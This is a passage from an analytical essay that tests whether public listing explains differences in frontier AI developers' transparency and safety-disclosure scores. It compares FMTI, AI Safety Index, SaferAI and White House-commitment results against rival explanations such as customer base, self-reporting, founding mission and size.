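Adding Microsoft would give three listed and three private frontier developers, and 20 possible groupings. Whatever Microsoft scored, the result could not be rarer than 1 in 4, because five of the 20 groupings would always combine Microsoft with a pair that did at least as well as Google and Meta in the FMTI, or at least as badly in the AI Safety Index. Microsoft's score could still change the size of the gap a lot. In other assessments it has been neither the best nor the worst of the group, with 73% on the White House commitments, just behind Google, and 18%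 from SaferAI, the median.

Future editions will provide even weaker evidence on whether listing status predicts disclosure, because OpenAI is now the only private company among the six developers. If listing status were unrelated to disclosure, OpenAI would still have a 1 in 6 chance of ranking first and the same chance of ranking last.

### Companies with the same status

When the researchers scored them, Google and Meta were listed, and Anthropic and xAI were private. Differences within these pairs can't come from listing status, and they are much larger than the gap between the listed and private groups.

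| Difference | FMTI | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed average and private average, five frontier developers | 4.3 | 0.20 |
| Google and Meta | 10 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and xAI | 32 | 2.01 |

Among these five developers, pairs with the same listing status were also no more alike in what they disclosed than pairs with different statuses. Same-status pairs matched on an average of 71.5 of the FMTI's 100 indicators, compared with 72 for the other pairs.

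Meta's and OpenAI's disclosure also changed a lot while their listing status stayed the same. According to Stanford CRFM, they ranked first and second in 2023 among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the FMTI. In 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Harder questions explain only part of this decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier, and in 2025 it named no supplier. Meta went from disclosing that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips to disclosing only the type of chip and the total hours.

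Meta's score in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rose after the winter 2025 edition. The company was publicly listed during both this rise and the earlier decline.

### Rival explanations

Several other characteristics of the 13 companies in the FMTI predict their scores better than listing does.

| Characteristic | Average with it | Average without it | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
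| Sells mainly to businesses | 68.0 (4 companies) | 28.6 (9) | 62% |
| Wrote its own report for the index | 54.1 (7) | 25.0 (6) | 39% |
| Released the scored model's weights | 50.0 (5) | 34.9 (8) | 10% |
| Listed | 46.4 (5) | 37.1 (8) | 4% |
| Belongs to the Frontier Model Forum | 38.4 (5) | 42.1 (8) | 1% |

The last column would be 0% if both groups had the same average, and 100% if the averages differed but all the companies within each group had the same score. The percentages can't be added together because the characteristics overlap. IBM has the first four characteristics, so its score of 95 raises the average for each of them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

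The listed companies' lead shrinks when companies are compared with others that have similar customers. Among companies that sell mainly to businesses, the listed ones (IBM and Amazon) average 67 and the private ones (Writer and AI21 Labs) average 69. Among the other nine, listed companies average 33 and private ones 27. Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher on average, but Amazon scored only 39, seven points below Anthropic, which Wan and colleagues put in a mixed category because it also has a consumer app.

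Four of the five listed companies wrote their own reports for the index, but only three of the eight private ones did. This difference explains almost all of the listed companies' lead. Among companies that wrote reports, the listed ones averaged 51.5 and the private ones 57.7. Among those that didn't, Alibaba, the only listed company, scored 26 and the private ones averaged 24.8.

Listing might still matter indirectly if listed companies are more willing to write reports because they already employ people to prepare disclosures. But the wider list of companies that Wan and colleagues contacted gives this only weak support. Of the 22 they name, four of the ten listed companies wrote reports, compared with three of the 12 private ones. Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia, all listed, declined.

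Those refusals also inflate the listed companies' lead. Of the companies that had not written a report, the team scored five of the nine private ones but only one of the six listed ones. If every unscored company had received 25, the average for scored companies without their own reports, the listed companies' lead would fall from 9.3 points to 2.6.

Releasing model weights earns a company some points automatically, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released theirs and average just under 30, below the average for companies that didn't. Writer, which kept its weights private, scored 72.

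**Founding mission.** OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe, and they lead the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and the White House scores. Wang and colleagues found that, of 16 companies, only these two showed that they had tested for all the risks named in the commitments. Only these two had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Axios considered Anthropic's legally stated purpose more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

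Yet xAI also started as a public benefit corporation, and it is at or near the bottom of most of these rankings. IBM, an ordinary listed company, has the highest score in the FMTI's history. A safety mission may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI publish long safety reports, but neither company has described its training data or computing power in much detail.

Musk led xAI before and after it listed, and its model cards did not change consistently, which fits the idea that leaders matter more than listing. However, the FMTI scores of Meta and OpenAI fell sharply in 2025 while Mark Zuckerberg and Altman were still in charge. If leadership explains these changes, the leaders' priorities must have changed, and outsiders have no independent measure of those priorities. Inferring them from the disclosures and then using them to explain the same disclosures would be circular.

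Company size may affect disclosure. In Wang and colleagues' scoring of companies on the White House commitments, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Most of the members are very large companies with staff to write policies. Within the forum, the private members, OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 82% and the four listed ones 71%. Some of the forum's lead comes from the scoring method, because membership was the main way to earn a point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks.

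Size doesn't predict openness in general. Apple is larger than most of the companies it was compared with but came last, with 13%. In the FMTI, forum members scored slightly below the other companies, which were often more willing to disclose how they built their models.

Good results on capability tests help a company sell a model, while results on the model's dangers might expose the company to lawsuits. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) published capability results, but only four published risk results when they released the model. Of those four, IBM was listed, and AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI were private. This pattern would fit if the threat of shareholder lawsuits made listed companies more cautious, but the sample is very small.

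Lawsuits can also lead a company to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute reports that families have sued OpenAI, claiming that its chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about the effects of chatbots on mental health.

Wan and colleagues attribute differences in disclosure to company choice, because companies behave differently under similar pressures. AI21 Labs scored 92% on data acquisition and xAI 0%, while Writer scored 100% on computing power and OpenAI 0%. These scores show that companies have a real choice, but not why they choose differently. Customers, founders or shareholders could influence that choice.

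### The best case for listing

The indices cover little of what securities law requires companies to disclose. The AI Safety Index has no indicators about a company's accounts. Its governance section covers legal structure and whistleblowing. xAI got an F in that section, even though SpaceX's S-1 had been public for two weeks when the institute stopped gathering evidence.

That filing contained a lot of new information. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. The segment accounted for $7.72 billion of the group's $10.1 billion in capital spending that quarter. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called the S-1 one of the most significant views yet into the legal issues of running a frontier AI platform.

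An index could score developers on whether the public can see their audited accounts, largest shareholders, executive pay and major lawsuits, either directly or through a parent's filings. In December 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic would score well. OpenAI would score badly, although it has disclosed some of its largest owners' stakes. With only one private company, a permutation test could not show that listing explains the difference, but we know that it does because the law requires companies that list to make these disclosures. Companies start making them when they publish an S-1, a few weeks before their shares start trading.

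This effect does not extend far into the details of AI development. The FMTI gives developers one point for disclosing what the scored model cost to build and another for disclosing how the staff working on it are organised. Only IBM, which is listed, and Writer, which is private, earned the first point. They and AI21 Labs earned the second. Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba publish audited group-wide accounts but earned neither point.

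SaferAI gave the private companies higher scores for risk governance than the listed ones, even though listed companies might also be expected to explain more clearly who makes decisions about safety and who checks them, because they have to do this for their accounts.

| Status | Companies and risk-governance scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Microsoft 25%, Nvidia 23%, Amazon 21%, Naver 18%, Meta 15%, Google DeepMind 12% | 19% |
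| Private | Anthropic 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Magic 10%, Cohere 7% | 26% |

Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit in their safety frameworks. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, but the average for private companies is still 23% without G42. The test is not quite fair to listed companies, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and would have given no credit to a company that described its oversight of AI in a proxy statement.

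The financial and ownership information can still help outsiders judge a developer's safety decisions. A company that loses billions of dollars a quarter on AI may be under pressure to release a model before its tests are finished. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended registration statement, states that Musk can elect a majority of the board through one class of shares and the remaining directors through his overall voting power, so a director who overruled him on a release would be unlikely to stay in office. Outsiders would still need the system card to learn whether the model was dangerous.
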